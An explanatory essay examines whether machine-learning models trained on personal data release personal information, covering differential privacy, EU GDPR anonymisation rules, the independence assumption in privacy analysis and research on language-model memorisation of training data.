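# Whether Models Trained on Personal Data Release Personal Information, and the Independence Assumption in Data-Protection Analysis

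## Mechanisms, releases and personal data

Anonymisation means turning data about people into something that no longer relates to anyone identifiable. Hospitals, statistical offices and companies do it so they can share what they have learned without exposing the people they learned it from. It also has a legal benefit, because European data-protection law does not apply to anonymous information. Statisticians and lawyers have argued for about half a century over when a table or a survey file counts as anonymous. The argument now extends to machine-learning models, because companies train them on large amounts of personal data and then sell access to them or post them online for anyone to copy.

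Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patient records to draft discharge letters, then puts the model on a public website. No outsider ever sees a record. Has the hospital published anything about its patients?

The answer depends on what a model is. A model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. To set the weights, a training program feeds the model examples from the records, measures how far its output is from the right one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The finished weights are a function of the patient records, though nobody can trace a single weight to a particular patient. A language model takes text, called a prompt, as input and produces more text. The hospital can therefore give outsiders access either by handing over the weights or by keeping them on its own server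 and answering prompts.

In privacy theory, a mechanism is any procedure, possibly with random steps, that takes a dataset as input and produces an output. A release is an output that someone outside can see. The hospital's training process is a mechanism, and the published weights and every answer to a prompt are releases. In *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations*, Cohen, Altman and colleagues (2024) treat a legal rule on anonymisation as a way of sorting mechanisms into those whose outputs may be released and those whose outputs may not. Any sensible rule must block the identity mechanism, which returns the dataset verbatim, and permit the zero mechanism, which ignores the data and always prints "0". It must also permit something more informative than the zero mechanism, or nobody could publish anything useful. A trained model falls somewhere between these two extremes,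 and the analysis has to determine where.

### Why the look of the output settles nothing

A file that contains only numbers can still reveal personal information, because what a release reveals depends on how it was made. *A principled approach to defining anonymization* (Altman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a school that announces a representative ninth-grade grade average of 3.5. If the school got the figure by taking the alphabetically first student's average, it has published that student's grades. Suppose the school instead combines the most common first name, the most common surname, and the average age and grades, and announces that John Smith, fourteen, has an average of 3.1. This looks like a gross breach, but if a real John Smith joins the class the following week, the announcement reveals nothing about him, because nobody used his records to make it.

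The analysis therefore depends on how the output would have differed had the data been different. Even a refusal can reveal information. Altman and colleagues describe a query system that holds the ages of two men and a woman, Frida, and declines any question whose answer would reveal one person's age. An analyst who knows their names and genders asks for the highest age in the group and gets 75. The analyst then asks for the highest age among the men, and the system refuses. Its rule would have allowed an answer if one of the men were 75, so Frida must be 75.

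Aggregation does not remove the problem either. Altman and colleagues cite a 2018 internal study in which the US Census Bureau used only the statistical tables published after the 2010 census to reconstruct sex, age, race, ethnicity and detailed location for 46% of the population. By matching the results against commercial databases, the Bureau correctly identified 52 million people by name. Altman and colleagues conclude that the same rules should apply to every format, including tables, charts, query systems and trained models.

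*Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Strobel and Shokri, 2022) distinguishes direct leakage, in which an outsider gains access to the data itself, from indirect leakage, in which an outsider infers information about the data from the model. Encryption and access control protect against direct leakage but don't limit what an outsider can infer from the model's weights. Keeping the hospital's records encrypted throughout would therefore not rule out indirect leakage.

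To analyse the process instead of the product, one has to know what the process was. The standard analysis also relies on the independence assumption, which is that the mechanism would have been the same if any one person's data had been different.

### Learning about Bob and learning about smokers

Some of what a release reveals about people is not a breach. Suppose the hospital's records are used in a study which finds that smoking causes lung cancer. Bob's employer, who knows that Bob smokes, reads the study, correctly concludes that he has a higher risk of cancer, and perhaps passes him over for promotion. Bob has learned something useful but also suffered some harm. However, the study would have reached the same finding without Bob's record, so the employer's conclusion does not depend on his having taken part.

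This is a population-level inference, meaning a conclusion about a person that one could draw equally well without that person's data. An individual-level inference is one that somebody could draw only because the mechanism used that person's data. If the hospital's model completes a sentence about Bob with the date of his biopsy, and could not have done so without his file in its training data, that is an individual-level inference.

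Statistical inference and privacy violations are easy to confuse, and specialists have publicly disagreed about the difference. In 2021 a working paper by Kenny and colleagues criticised the privacy protection planned for the 2020 US census. They had used protected census data to predict the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from surname and address, found the predictions as accurate as with the older data, and inferred that the protection might not be universal. Ten privacy researchers pointed out in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) that such a predictor captures how surnames, places and ethnicity are correlated in the population. If a voter moves across the country, the prediction changes even though the voter's race does not. They wrote that counting such a prediction as a breach would be "to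 define science to be a privacy attack."

In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed roughly the stricter standard, which forbids every inference. Under his proposal, nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a statistical database that they could not have learned without it. The smoking study fails this standard. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) attributes this failure to the baseline used in the test. If the test compares what an attacker believes before and after a release, all new knowledge counts as a violation, including general knowledge about smoking.

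Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no better design can avoid this problem. In their example, Terry Gross's height is secret, but an attacker knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Although this reveals little on its own, the attacker can calculate Gross's height once someone publishes average heights by nationality.

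The proof generalises the trick. A useful release lets its readers learn something they could not have guessed, say a string of answers *w* about the data. Someone who knows the database can extract from *w* a shorter string *r* of nearly random bits, use *r* to scramble a secret *y*, and give the attacker the result as a hint. On its own, the hint looks like noise, but once the release is out, the attacker can work out *w*, recompute *r* and unscramble the secret. A more elaborate version works even if the release is only approximately accurate. Dwork and Naor concede that such an attacker is "arguably contrived", and they do not want anyone to give up on limiting disclosure. But on their account the obstacle is the release's usefulness, so better engineering cannot remove it. They also note that a variant of the result applies even to people who are not in the database and so have no record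 there to protect.

Cormode (2018), in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, built a simple classifier from deliberately noisy counts and used it to guess people's occupation, marital status or income from their other attributes. It was right up to 85% of the time for the people about whom it was most confident. It was about as accurate for people whose records were not used to build it, so these are population-level inferences. Cormode agrees that this breaks no formal guarantee, but argues that "an attack is in the eye of the beholder", because an attacker who learns your income does not care whether you took part in the survey.

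Employers and insurers can harm you by using predictions based on a survey, but that harm is weaker evidence that anonymisation failed. Withdrawing your record would not have prevented it, and the only technical way to prevent it is to keep the survey from producing any findings. Rules on how employers and insurers may use predictions seem a better way to address it.

### Differential privacy and the meaning of ε

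If the right comparison is between a world with Bob's record and a world without it, one can write the comparison down. Let D be a dataset and D' the same dataset with one person's record added or removed. A mechanism M satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

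The probabilities come from randomness in the mechanism, usually noise added deliberately. Suppose the hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have diabetes. One patient can change the count by at most 1, and the standard method adds noise with a typical size of 1/ε, so at ε = 0.1 the published figure will be off by about 10. That error hardly matters if the true count is 8,000, but it is enough to hide whether Bob was counted.

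The inequality can be read as a limit on how much an output can change an attacker's odds. Suppose an attacker knows every record in the file except Bob's and wants to know whether Bob's is there too. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's odds after seeing the output equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the output's probability with Bob's record to its probability without it. Differential privacy caps this ratio at e^ε.

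An attacker who starts with a 50% suspicion about Bob has odds of 1 to 1. With ε = 1, those odds can rise to at most 2.72 to 1, a probability of about 73%. With ε = 8, they can rise to about 2,981 to 1, or 99.97%. The limit on the odds grows exponentially with ε, so ε = 8 guarantees Bob almost no protection. An attacker who starts with a 1% suspicion could end up near 97% at ε = 8, compared with less than 3% at ε = 1.

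These figures are upper bounds for an attacker who has nearly perfect background knowledge and sees the most revealing output the definition permits. A mechanism with ε = 8 may leak far less in practice, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will. The figures also cover only whether Bob is in the data. The attacker may still revise their estimate of his cancer risk as much as the evidence on smokers warrants.

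Strobel and Shokri describe the same comparison for models as a game. Someone trains one model on a dataset that includes a certain person and another on the same dataset without that person, then gives an adversary access to one of the two, and the adversary must guess which it is. How often the adversary can guess correctly measures how much the model reveals about that person beyond the general patterns it was meant to learn. If training satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1, an adversary who starts from even odds can never be more than 73% sure.

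Post-processing is any computation on a release that does not use the original data again. It cannot reveal more about that data than the release already did, so any limit on what a file of weights reveals also applies to every answer computed from the weights. The hospital therefore exposes at least as much by publishing the weights as it would by answering prompts with them, and usually more.

### Personal and anonymous data in EU law

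The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines personal data in Article 4(1) as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The article, which Korff (2025) reproduces in full, adds that a person can be identified directly or indirectly, including by a name, a number, location data or traits such as genetic or economic identity. Recital 26, part of the explanatory preamble, describes anonymous information as information that does not relate to such a person, or that once did but no longer allows anyone to identify them. Whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use, given their cost, the time they take and the technology available.

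The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend this wording in Article 4(1), so that data would not necessarily be personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the member states had agreed to keep the existing definition but the European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

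In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, put its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* out for consultation. Under the draft, information is personal data if it relates to a person, through its content, purpose or effect, and if someone can identify that person, which means distinguish them from others so as to treat them differently. Identification does not require a name, since on a street with many black suits and many dogs, "the person in a black suit who is also walking a dog" may pick out exactly one individual. For data to be anonymous, the likelihood of identification need not be zero, but it must be insignificant in reality. The answer can differ between holders, so patient extracts may be personal data for the hospital that made them and anonymous for an independent research institute that has no way of identifying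 anyone.

The distinction between Bob and smokers in general also applies here. In the EDPB's example, someone might infer that Connor likes green from the statement that green is a popular colour. The inference is personal data about Connor, but the statement is not. To tell such cases apart when the computation is opaque, the EDPB suggests producing the output again without the person's records and checking whether the inference still works. Differential privacy makes the same with-and-without comparison, but it limits the difference with a number, ε, whereas the law uses a standard of insignificance.

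If the hospital's weights are anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to them and does not stop anyone from copying, selling or keeping them. If they are personal data, the hospital needs a legal basis under Article 6 to publish them and, because health data belongs to a specially protected category, an exemption under Article 9(2). It must also tell patients what it is doing, and it may have to notify them and the regulator after a security incident. Those who download the weights for their own purposes also have duties under the GDPR if they have means of identifying patients that they are reasonably likely to use.

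Anonymising patient records is itself processing of personal data, even when it succeeds, so the hospital needs a legal basis for it, has to be open about it, and should document how it tested the result. According to the EDPB, if better techniques later raise the likelihood of identification above insignificant, the data becomes personal again and the controller, the organisation that decides how and why to process it, is responsible for any processing from then on. A hospital that withdraws a table from its website can hope that few people kept a copy, but it is much less likely to be able to recall a popular model.

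## The independence assumption and why a trained model breaks it

The with-and-without comparison holds the mechanism fixed while Bob's record changes. This makes sense for the hospital's diabetes count, because the instruction "count the patients with diabetes and add noise" would have been the same whoever the patients were. But if an administrator wrote the instruction after reading Bob's file, a different file might have led to a different instruction. An analyst who holds the instruction fixed will then miss whatever it reveals about Bob.

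The independence assumption rules this out. Cohen and colleagues state it strictly, so that it covers any change to a person's information. The mechanism must stay the same even if we replace Bob's whole file with any other, not just if we correct his age.

The assumption permits the use of knowledge about people in general. Cohen and colleagues allow the choice of mechanism to depend on the population from which the data come, including its mean and variance, and on the database schema, which lists the attributes recorded. The hospital can use national diabetes statistics to decide how much noise its count can tolerate, and it can include a field for diagnoses because every hospital records them. However, if its software builds the menu of possible diagnoses from its patients' files, a very rare disease will appear only if some patient has it, so even a blank form would reveal that diagnosis.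 Similarly, the hospital may have to estimate the population's mean age from the mean age of its own patients, which depends slightly on Bob's record even though the population's mean does not.

Cohen and colleagues need the assumption for a legal argument. Altman and colleagues had proposed six principles for rules on anonymisation, and Cohen and colleagues turn them into tests that a rule can pass or fail. Under process protection, a release must be judged by the relation between the input data and the output. Under inclusion-based protection, something counts as information about Bob only if the release reveals it because his data was in the input. Transparency requires a release to stay safe even when outsiders know exactly how the mechanism works. The remaining principles are format neutrality, composition awareness (small leaks from several releases add up) and protective assumptions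 (a rule should depend on as few assumptions as possible about who will use the release). Cohen and colleagues use the principles to criticise Opinion 05/2014, the European guidance on anonymisation. The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 update that opinion, according to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2026) in *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines*.

### "Alice is tall"

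In a footnote, Cohen and colleagues describe a process that outputs the sentence "Alice is tall" regardless of the data it receives. If the process is independent of the data, this is perfect anonymisation. A programmer who has never met Alice or seen her records might type the sentence as a placeholder. It may be true, but reading it gives nobody more reason to believe it. Cohen and colleagues say the same of a mechanism that always prints "Kilroy was here." The law might restrict such a sentence for other reasons, such as defamation, but not to protect the people in the dataset.

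If the programmer opens Alice's medical record, sees that she is 1.85 metres tall, and then types the sentence, the program is still the same, character for character. A reader who knows how the programmer worked now learns something about Alice's height. But someone who runs the program with and without Alice's record in the input will get the same output both times and may conclude that the program reveals nothing about her. Cohen and colleagues conclude that one then has to examine whether the process that created the program connected anyone's information to the output.

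This result is awkward for a theory in which mechanisms are judged by what they do to their inputs. Cohen and colleagues themselves argue elsewhere in the paper that two algorithms with the same input-output behaviour should get the same verdict. In their example, someone wants to publish the nationality and COVID status of every member of the European Parliament without names. One algorithm sorts the records by name and then replaces the names with consecutive numbers. The other does the same, but shuffles records that share a nationality and COVID status among themselves before numbering. Because the shuffled records are identical apart from their names, the two algorithms give exactly the same output on every input, even though the shuffle seems to make it harder to match records to people. With either algorithm, an outsider can read the alphabetically first member's COVID status off the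 first line.

The two "Alice is tall" programs also behave identically, yet they must be judged differently. The parliamentary case differs because somebody could have written both algorithms before any member took a COVID test. Identical behaviour justifies treating two programs the same way only when the choice of program carries no information about the people concerned. Testing the programs on sample inputs cannot show whether it does.

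### When a secret picks the mechanism

A simple example, which is not from Cohen and colleagues, shows how large the error can be. Let M₀ be a mechanism that always outputs 0, and M₁ one that always outputs 1, whatever the input. For any two datasets, each mechanism gives its one output with probability 1, so the ratio of the probabilities is 1, or e⁰. Each therefore satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0, the strongest possible guarantee.

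Alice's record contains a secret bit, which is 1 if she has a certain disease and 0 if not. An administrator looks at the bit, runs M₁ if it is 1 and M₀ if it is 0, and publishes the result, which is Alice's bit. If an auditor asks what the mechanism was, the administrator can truthfully produce a program with ε = 0.

The analysis should cover the whole procedure M, which looks at the bit, picks a mechanism and runs it. M outputs 1 with probability 1 if Alice has the disease and with probability 0 if she does not. No finite ε can satisfy the inequality in the definition, because e^ε times zero is zero.

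Suppose the administrator is less reliable, and picks the mechanism that matches Alice's bit with probability 3/4 and the other one with probability 1/4. Then

$$\frac{\Pr[M = 1 \mid \text{bit} = 1]}{\Pr[M = 1 \mid \text{bit} = 0]} = \frac{3/4}{1/4} = 3, \qquad \varepsilon = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$$

If an outsider thought there was a 50% chance that Alice had the disease, seeing a 1 raises that estimate to 75% (odds of 3 to 1). An estimate of 10% rises to 25%. If the administrator matches the bit only 51% of the time, ε falls to about 0.04, and seeing a 1 raises the 50% estimate to 51%. M₀ and M₁ each have ε = 0 in both cases, so all the leakage comes from the choice between them.

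Schmutte and Yoder (2022), in *Information Design for Differential Privacy*, extend the problem from one bit to a whole database. They study how a statistical agency should choose a mechanism to make the output as useful as possible. An agency that already knew the contents of the database could choose a mechanism that prints those contents whatever its input. This mechanism is constant, so it has ε = 0, yet it publishes everyone's records. Schmutte and Yoder therefore require the agency to commit to a mechanism before it sees the data.

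Schmutte and Yoder allow the agency to know more than outsiders do about the population, and its choice of mechanism may reveal some of that knowledge. An outsider might then revise an estimate about Alice, but they don't count this as a privacy violation in the sense of differential privacy, because the information did not come from the protected database. They point out that the US Census Bureau designed its mechanism for the 2020 redistricting files using demonstration data based on earlier census data. This keeps the design independent of the 2020 answers. But many of the same people had answered the earlier census, and the guarantee for the 2020 files does not cover whatever the design reveals about their earlier answers.

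Theorists had stated the condition much earlier. Kifer and Lin (2012), in *An Axiomatic View of Statistical Privacy and Utility*, propose two axioms that almost any definition of privacy should satisfy. One, convexity, allows a publisher with two acceptable mechanisms to choose between them by tossing a fair or biased coin. They argue that either mechanism leaves enough uncertainty about the data, so the publisher should be free to use either, "as long as this choice does not depend on the true inputs." The other axiom, on post-processing, similarly requires any randomness in the later computation to be independent of the data.

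The blog post *A quick observation on the provenance of randomness in privacy* notes that when Kifer and Machanavajjhala restated the convexity axiom in a later paper, they left out the independence condition. The post shows how a dishonest employee could exploit the omission. The employee has two approved ways of answering a query. One returns a number, and the other returns the same number as text. Turning a number into text reveals nothing, so if one way is acceptable, both are. The employee sends an outsider a number if a man called Daniel is HIV-positive and text if he is not, and can still prove to the employer that every answer met the standard.

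### Privacy definitions that let the data choose

Even an honest administrator can introduce the same dependence through the choice of privacy definition. Differential privacy compares every pair of datasets that differ in one record, including many that look nothing like the hospital's. Individual differential privacy, a proposed relaxation, compares only the hospital's actual dataset with the datasets one record away from it. The hospital may then calculate from its data how much changing one record could change this particular answer, and add noise in proportion. If no single change could affect the answer, the hospital adds no noise.

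The answers become much more accurate, but *Reconstruction Attacks on Aggressive Relaxations of Differential Privacy* (Protivash, Durrell and colleagues, 2022) shows how to reconstruct the entire dataset from them, even though they are supposed to be protected. The reasoning sounds sensible because the hospital only publishes results from the dataset it has. The paper reports that the idea was gaining support outside the privacy field, including guarded interest from economists and statisticians who wanted the Census Bureau to stop using differential privacy.

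An analyst can find out whether Bob is in the file by asking a question whose answer gets noise only if he is. Suppose the analyst can describe Bob precisely enough that nobody else fits, and asks whether more than one patient matches the description. If Bob is not in the file, no patient matches. Changing one record could raise the number to one at most, so the answer would still be no, and the hospital adds no noise and returns exactly 0 for no. If Bob is in the file, one patient matches, and changing another record could make it two, so the hospital adds noise. With ε = 0.0001, which ought to mean very strong protection, the noise has a typical size of 10,000, and the answer might come back as 6,214.3. Because this is not exactly 0, the analyst knows that Bob is in the file. A smaller ε makes the attack easier because it makes the noise larger.

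Protivash and colleagues tested a general version of the attack on the records of 45,211 bank customers. Two queries could establish whether a given person was in the data, however small ε was. For the 1,815 people with a unique combination of age, marital status, education, job and housing loan, it took about 30 queries on average to find the account balance and about 131 to find the complete record, the same as with no protection. Adding some noise to every answer does not solve the problem, because the analyst can repeat a query and measure how widely the answers vary. In two million simulations, 100 repetitions that shared a fixed total ε were enough to identify the amount of noise 98.8% of the time.

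These attacks require an analyst who can choose the queries, so publishing one fixed table in this way would be less dangerous. But Protivash and colleagues also prove a general result about what they call a hint, which is whatever the publisher learns from the data before choosing a mechanism. Definitions of this kind allow the hint to leak at any ε, and under individual differential privacy the hint can amount to the whole dataset. If the publisher gets no hint and the definition covers every pair of datasets that differ in one record, the definition reduces to ordinary differential privacy.

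Even careful publishers often release small hints. The Census Bureau used exact state populations in its 2020 releases, and many research papers treat the number of records in a dataset as public. One resident makes very little difference to what an outsider learns from a state's population, so a publisher can reasonably accept such a leak if it recognises that the guarantee does not cover it.

The data can also influence the choice without any uncounted leak, provided the privacy calculation includes the effect of that choice. Suppose the hospital publishes its noisy diabetes count at ε = 0.1, sees a figure of about 8,000, and decides to publish a breakdown by age at ε = 0.4 too. The decision depends on patients' records only through the published count, so anybody who saw that count could have predicted it. The total ε is the sum of the two values, 0.5. *Additive Noise Mechanisms for Making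 Randomized Approximation Algorithms Differentially Private* (2022) proves a version of this result, showing that choosing later mechanisms based on earlier protected outputs does not break differential privacy.

### Conclusions that fail without independence

Cohen and colleagues draw several seemingly obvious conclusions about mechanisms, including that a constant output, like that of the zero mechanism, is harmless. The administrator's use of M₁ shows why this conclusion depends on the independence assumption. M₁ still conveys nothing about the data it receives when it runs, but the administrator had read Alice's record earlier, and the output conveys information from it.

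Another conclusion, familiar from the smoking study, is that a release does not relate to anyone whose data was not in the input. By this reasoning, when the "Alice is tall" program runs on a file that contains only Bob's record, the output does not relate to Alice, even if the programmer took her height from her medical file. The reasoning considers only the data present when the program ran, but in that case Alice's data would have entered earlier, when the programmer wrote it.

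Cohen and colleagues define the transparent complement of a mechanism A as a mechanism, A*, that outputs A's result together with a detailed description of A, such as its code. Under their transparency principle, A is acceptable only if A* is too. The idea comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

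An independent mechanism that satisfies differential privacy passes this test. Its code would have been the same whatever Bob's record contained, so attaching the code to the output adds a constant, and A* has exactly the same ε as A. The hospital can tell everyone that it adds noise with a typical size of 10 to its diabetes count, as long as it keeps secret the particular random number it drew.

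If people's data influenced a program's code, publishing the code is a second release, in addition to the output. In an extreme case, a program might ignore its input and print 0, but contain the full patient list in a comment. Publishing its code would reveal the whole list, even though its output reveals nothing about the patients.

Code can fail the transparency test without depending on the data. For the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses, the Census Bureau protected households by swapping some of their attributes with those of other households. Altman and colleagues explain that the Bureau did not publish the swap rate because revealing it would have increased the risk of disclosure. The protection therefore relied partly on outsiders not knowing the procedure. When code has a patient list in a comment, however, the procedure itself contains the personal information, so keeping the procedure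 secret means keeping part of the data secret.

### A model as a mechanism acting on prompts

Cohen and colleagues note in a single sentence that models derived from data depart from the independence assumption, and give OpenAI's language model GPT-4 as an example. Their point becomes clearer with a little notation. Let w be the weights of the hospital's discharge-letter model, and let M_w(x) be its answer to a prompt x. A doctor who types in notes about a patient called Carol might want to know whether the answer will reveal them. Differential privacy for the prompt would require, for any two prompts x and x' that count as neighbours,

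$$\Pr[M_w(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M_w(x') \in S]$$

The same w appears on both sides. The inequality concerns what happens when Carol's notes change and the model stays as it is.

Bob's records entered earlier, when the hospital ran its training process T on a dataset D and obtained the weights w = T(D). To find out what an answer reveals about Bob, one has to keep the prompt fixed and compare the model trained with his records with the model trained without them:

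$$M_{T(D)}(x) \quad \text{and} \quad M_{T(D')}(x)$$

The inequality for Carol does not limit the difference between these two. A model that ignored its prompt and always printed Bob's discharge letter would satisfy Carol's inequality with ε = 0. Such a model is a longer version of the "Alice is tall" program, produced by an optimisation procedure instead of a programmer who looked at the file.

Conversely, the hospital might train its model so carefully that no patient's records noticeably affect the weights, which would keep Bob safe. The model might still repeat whatever a doctor types into it, and Carol's notes would then reach anyone who sees the output.

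Altman and colleagues make the same distinction with a medical model that relates patients' genetic markers to the right dose of warfarin, a drug against blood clots. Researchers had shown that someone who knows a patient's dose can use such a model to infer the patient's genetic markers. William takes warfarin, but the model's makers never used his data. Altman and colleagues therefore hold that the model does not relate to William, but that an inference someone draws by applying it to his dose does. Building a model and applying it are separate acts of processing, and William's data is used only in the second, whereas the hospital used Bob's data to build its model.

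A hospital that treats the model as the mechanism will probably also be wrong about transparency. A description of the discharge-letter model that lets someone else run it must include the weights. The rest of the code multiplies and adds them, and thousands of models may share it. The model's transparent complement is therefore an answer together with the weights, which came from the patients' records.

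Under the transparency principle, the hospital therefore cannot defend its model by arguing that outsiders can only send prompts to a server. If publishing the weights would endanger patients, the principle does not allow a rule to classify the model's answers as anonymous merely because the weights are secret. This standard is demanding, and EU law may treat a well-guarded server as some protection, since it considers only the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use. But keeping a file secret is weaker protection than making it safe to publish, because a secret file could leak or be sold.

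### Models that redact records or write synthetic data

The confusion is most likely when a hospital uses a model as a privacy tool. Suppose a hospital wants to share 10,000 discharge letters with researchers and uses a language model to remove or rewrite identifying details. To evaluate the tool, staff compare the original letters with the model's output. This comparison is right for the patients in those letters, but it leaves out the people whose data trained the model.

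How much this matters depends on what the tool can output. A model that can only delete words from a letter couldn't print a stranger's address from its training data, because every word it outputs was already in the letter. Somebody who studied its deletions might still learn a little about that data, for instance that the model recognises an unusual surname. A model that rewrites the letter freely could print the stranger's address.

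Some rewriting tools come with a formal guarantee. *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (2023) introduces one called DP-Prompt, which has a language model paraphrase a private document to hide who wrote it. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and picks one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. Raising a setting called the temperature, T, makes the choice more random. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) shows that this ordinary way of generating text is an instance of the exponential mechanism, a standard tool of differential privacy.

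*Thinking Outside of the Differential Privacy Box* (2024) sets out the resulting arithmetic. One first clips the scores so that they all lie within a band of width Δ. However much the document changes, no score can then move by more than Δ, and each token has

$$\varepsilon = \frac{2\Delta}{T}$$

With a band 10 wide and a temperature of 10, for example, ε is 2 for each token. These values add up, so a paraphrase of 100 tokens has ε = 200, which by itself guarantees the writer practically no privacy. A higher temperature lowers ε and makes the paraphrase more random.

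The guarantee covers only the document being paraphrased. It compares the paraphrases that one fixed model would produce from two different documents. Clipping also limits how far a change in the model's weights could alter the probability of any one token, because it keeps all scores within the band whatever produces them, provided nobody used the training data to set the band. However, people in the training data, such as Bob, are exposed by every paraphrase the model ever produces, because their records helped to set the weights, while the writer of a document is exposed by only one. After 1,000 documents of 100 tokens each, a writer's total is still 200, but Bob's is 200,000. If anyone publishes the weights, clipping doesn't protect him at all.

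Synthetic data raises the same question. A hospital can use differential privacy to adapt an existing language model to its patient records, then have the model write fictitious records with similar statistics. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) observes that recent methods of this kind rely heavily on models already trained on broad and often uncurated text, and that the guarantee typically covers only the target dataset, here the hospital's records. If a fictitious patient has a real person's telephone number, taken from a web page in the earlier training data, the hospital's guarantee still holds, because its patients' records need not have contributed to the disclosure.

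A model can also undermine a release that was safe before. Suppose the hospital publishes a table with differential privacy and then asks its discharge-letter model to write a commentary on it. Post-processing the table can't reveal anything more about the patients than the table does, provided it doesn't use the original data again. The commentary breaks this condition because the hospital trained the model on the same patients' raw records, and the model draws on those records through its weights. The commentary might therefore mention Bob's biopsy, which no one could learn from the table alone.

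### Moving the analysis to the training process

Cohen and colleagues propose a simple repair for models derived from data, which is to analyse the process that created the model, "if that process is itself independent of the data." The mechanism is then the training process T, which takes the set of patient records as input and outputs the weights.

The conclusions that failed for the model hold again for T. A training process that ignored the records and always produced the same weights would be harmless, because it was written without looking at the records. Someone whose data was not in the training set, such as William, is unaffected by the release of the weights. The transparent complement, which consists of the weights and the training code, is also harmless, because the code would have been the same for any set of patients. The weights are now part of the mechanism's output instead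 of its description, so the analysis can account for them. Answers to prompts count as post-processing of the weights, as long as the prompts bring in no more of the patients' data.

The repair treats T as the fixed mechanism so that the with-and-without comparison can answer the question, but it does not make the weights safe. A training process can be independent of the data in the required sense and still copy every record into the weights, just as the identity mechanism is independent and returns the whole dataset.

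The condition matters because T can fail in the same way as the model did. Suppose the hospital's engineers try two training processes on the patient records and keep whichever gives better results. Each process might satisfy differential privacy on its own, but the choice between them depends on the records, just as the choice between M₀ and M₁ depended on Alice's bit. Data-dependent settings, filters and starting weights all raise this problem, and the general solution is to widen the mechanism again until it includes the full pipeline. The widening can stop because "Try these two processes and keep the better one" is an instruction that somebody could have written before seeing any patient's file. It can therefore serve as the mechanism, provided the analysis accounts for what the comparison reveals.

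A trained model does not necessarily leak personal information just because it breaks the independence assumption. Independence is a reason to think that a constant output, or an output about somebody outside the input, is harmless. Without independence, such an output may or may not be harmless. Cohen and colleagues say only that the "Alice is tall" process may reveal something about Alice if the assumption does not hold, and that one has to look at how the process came about. The administrator who matches Alice's bit 51% of the time also violates the assumption, but tells outsiders almost nothing.

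The same is true of weights. In a network with millions of them, replacing one patient's file will almost certainly alter some digits, so strict independence fails for nearly every model of this kind. How much anyone can learn from the altered digits is a matter of degree. Cohen and colleagues treat an output as unrelated to a person if it depends only slightly on that person's data and as related if it depends on the data significantly, and they accept a grey area in between. On the burden of proof, Cohen (2024) takes the view in the lecture slides *Crypto & Law (part 1)* that models are personal data "absent a good reason to think otherwise." That is a legal default for cases in which nobody has shown how much the weights depend on anyone, and it doesn't follow from the mathematics.

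The degree can also vary from one patient to the next. Cohen and colleagues imagine a mechanism that publishes the complete records of the men in a dataset and nothing about anyone else. They argue that its output relates to the men and not to the women, although the input included both. A training process might retain the details of an unusual case such as Bob's and almost nothing from thousands of routine ones. The weights would then relate to Bob and not to most of the other patients, and an average over the whole training set could easily hide this.

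## What trained models have been shown to reveal about people in their training data

Researchers can measure how far a model's weights depend on one person. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, call this dependence "leakage" and treat it as a property of the output, whether or not anyone exploits it. An attacker, or a researcher acting as one, can look for leakage in three main ways: by getting a model to reproduce text from its training data, by working out whether a particular record was in that data, or by estimating an unknown fact about someone. Published results range from reproducing complete books to doing barely better than guessing, and some of the information obtained is only population-level inference.

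### Counterfactual memorisation

The measure closest to the with-and-without comparison is counterfactual memorisation, which Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined for language models. One trains many models on random parts of a dataset and checks how well each predicts a document x. Let T be the training process, S a random subset of the data, and acc(T(S), x) the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. Then

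$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[\text{acc}(T(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[\text{acc}(T(S), x)\big]$$

The first term averages over models trained with x, and the second averages over models trained without it. The sentence "Paris is a city in France" scores close to zero because a model can learn it from thousands of other documents, while a letter full of details that appear nowhere else can score high.

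Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three collections (news, web pages and Wikipedia). Each model got a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300. They trained many models because random steps in training make any two runs differ, which makes it unreliable to compare just one model trained with the document and one trained without it.

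On the news collection, the models correctly predicted 47.6% of tokens in their training texts and 31.1% in unseen ones, so including a document in the training data raised accuracy on it by roughly 16 percentage points on average. 85% of documents scored 0.2 or less. An old announcement by the American Jewish Congress, printed in capital letters, scored 0.65, a report about a Texas pupil suspended by his school scored 0.28, and a formulaic notice about share options scored 0.04. The models were trained for 60 passes over their data, although their accuracy on unseen text began to fall after about five. The scores are therefore probably higher than an ordinary training run would produce, and the ranking of documents is more informative than the scores themselves.

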